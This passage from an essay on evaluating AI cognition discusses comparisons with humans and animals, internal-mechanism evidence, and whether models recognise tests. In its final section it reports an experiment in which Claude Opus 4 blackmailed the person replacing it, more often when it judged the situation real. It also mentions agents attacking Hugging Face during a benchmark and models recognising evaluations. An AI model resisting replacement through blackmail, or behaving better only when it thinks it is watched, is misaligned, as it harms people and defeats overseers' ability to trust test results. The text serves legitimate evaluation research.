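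But we have some indirect evidence about other people's minds, because they have brains like ours and grew up in similar ways. Ancestry can also provide some indirect evidence about animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor 6 to 8 million years ago, so they may have inherited their similar skill with tools from it. Scrub jays and cuttlefish both seem to remember what food they found, where and when. Their ancestors separated over 550 million years ago, so this memory may have evolved twice and could work differently in each.

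A language model has no common ancestor with us, and because it learned from human writing, it would tend to sound like a person even if it worked completely differently. Conversation is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a stranger, and researchers need to see more varied behaviour. The philosopher Julian Reiss, whom the encyclopedia cites, holds that support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how plausible those were. By that standard, a thousand more friendly chats would add very little support compared with a few new tasks on which memorised answers fail.

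### Unfair comparisons with people

Block worried that judges might be fooled by a program like ELIZA, or might reject an intelligent machine because its style of thinking seemed mechanical. Researchers can make the second mistake too.

One mistake is to demand that a machine work the way people do. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf treat this as a form of anthropocentric bias, or wrongly taking humans as the standard. Block imagines meeting Martians who write papers and make films as we do, but whose brains turn out to process information differently. It would be chauvinism to conclude that they had never been intelligent. Block's argument avoids this mistake because it excludes only certain mechanisms, such as a lookup table, and does not require a human one.

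The same applies to Sahin and colleagues' finding that a model's method for handling false beliefs seems more general than the human one. That difference alone is no reason to say that the model doesn't understand beliefs. It would be a reason if the model's method failed in situations that people handle easily.

The other mistake is to compare machines with an idealised human, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. For example, a critic might say that a model does not understand a grid puzzle because it sometimes gets the right answer from the wrong rule. People do this too, so it is more useful to measure how much more often the model does it. Rapaport observes that expert judges of conversation tend to compare a machine with an ideally intelligent person. The three-party trials made a fairer comparison, between the machine and whoever was on the other half of the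 screen.

A fair comparison between people and machines gives real people the same task under the same conditions, as the psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued. Matching the conditions will not always help the machine. For instance, it would probably have reduced GPT-5's lead over people at rock-paper-scissors.

### Evidence from inside the machine

Block's machine is a good argument for examining a system's internal workings. An hour of questions would not reveal how the machine works, but anyone who opened it would immediately see its list of conversations. By looking inside real models, researchers can find shortcuts that no tester has thought of. They can also find that a model uses one general method for several kinds of task, as Sahin and colleagues did.

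As with the recordings from the ConceptARC puzzles, finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. The model may also be only part of the mechanism. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of what has happened. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, so studying the model's internal activity alone could not have explained them.

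There is no agreed account of which mechanisms count as intelligent. Block thinks intelligence needs a certain "richness" of information processing but admits he cannot say what that is. Without an agreed account, people can reasonably disagree about another of Block's examples, a computer that works out the movement of every particle in your body and so types exactly what you would type. Block thinks this computer is arguably not intelligent, because it is calculating the paths of particles and not thinking about the conversation. Someone else could reply that it reproduces everything your brain does.

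The two sides would agree about the mechanism but still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Block seems to have had doubts too. According to Shieber, he later said that a similar claim, about a robot controlled by a description of a person's psychology, went too far. A lookup table is an easy case because it is so extreme, but language models are much harder to classify because they both memorise and generalise.

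Evidence from a model's internals is most useful when it leads to a new behavioural prediction. For example, if researchers find what looks like a shortcut inside a model, they can predict that the model will fail on problems where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the model solves those problems anyway, the researchers have misunderstood what they found.

### When the subject recognises the test

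People often behave differently in a test than they do elsewhere, but the discussion so far has assumed that subjects behave the same in both. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants infer what an experiment is about and how they are expected to behave. Orne had asked volunteers to fill sheet after sheet with additions and tear up each one after finishing it. They kept going for hours, apparently because they assumed that an experiment must have a point.

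A language model has learned from descriptions of experiments, so it may be able to tell what a test is for. Animals seldom pose this problem in the same form. The horse Clever Hans reacted to his questioner's movements, but he did not need to know that anyone was testing his arithmetic.

A model can recognise the material in a test without recognising that somebody is running an evaluation. Claude recognised the material when it classified the story about the flower as a false-belief task, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro when it named the papers behind some of the CogGym experiments.

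In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured the second kind of recognition. They showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be an evaluation. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the real evaluation as more likely to be one 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. The model could often recognise an evaluation when asked, but the result does not show how often a model considers whether it is being evaluated while it is working. Newer models may also be better at recognising evaluations.

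An experiment that Anthropic published the same year suggests that such suspicions can affect behaviour. Claude Opus 4 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the person responsible. Its prompt included an instruction to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the person in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

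The difference is large, but the researchers did not control whether the model suspected a test in a given run. More careful reasoning in some runs might have led the model both to suspect a test and to reject blackmail. To find out whether suspicion itself matters, an experimenter could keep the task the same and randomly vary one cue, such as whether the names look invented.

Agents that recognise a test do not always behave better. In the OpenAI incident, agents that were interested in how the benchmark scored them still attacked Hugging Face, and many agents expected a check that did not exist. An agent's behaviour in a test can therefore depend on its beliefs about the evaluator, even if those beliefs are false.

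Testers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of ordinary work, which include the untidy files and irrelevant messages that invented scenarios usually lack. They can also ask a separate copy of the model whether a scenario looks like a test, and rewrite the scenario if the answer is usually yes. But a model that does not mention being tested may still have detected the test, and once a test becomes public, later models may learn to recognise it.

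Another check is to compare test results with what the same model does in real use. Zhao and colleagues' collection of agents' records shows that researchers can study traits this way. If a model shares information with other agents in 95 per cent of tests but in only 60 per cent of similar real tasks, the test is a poor guide to real use, whatever the reason for the difference. The tasks must be closely matched, because real ones may also be longer or harder than those in the test.

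Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters more for some claims than for others. Block distinguishes a capacity from a disposition, with the example of a machine that could act intelligently but believes that doing so is not in its interest. A model that suspects a test cannot solve a new problem just by wanting to impress the tester, so a success is still good evidence of ability. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model may not have tried. A disposition to cooperate is harder to establish than the ability, because an agent may cooperate only when it thinks someone is checking.
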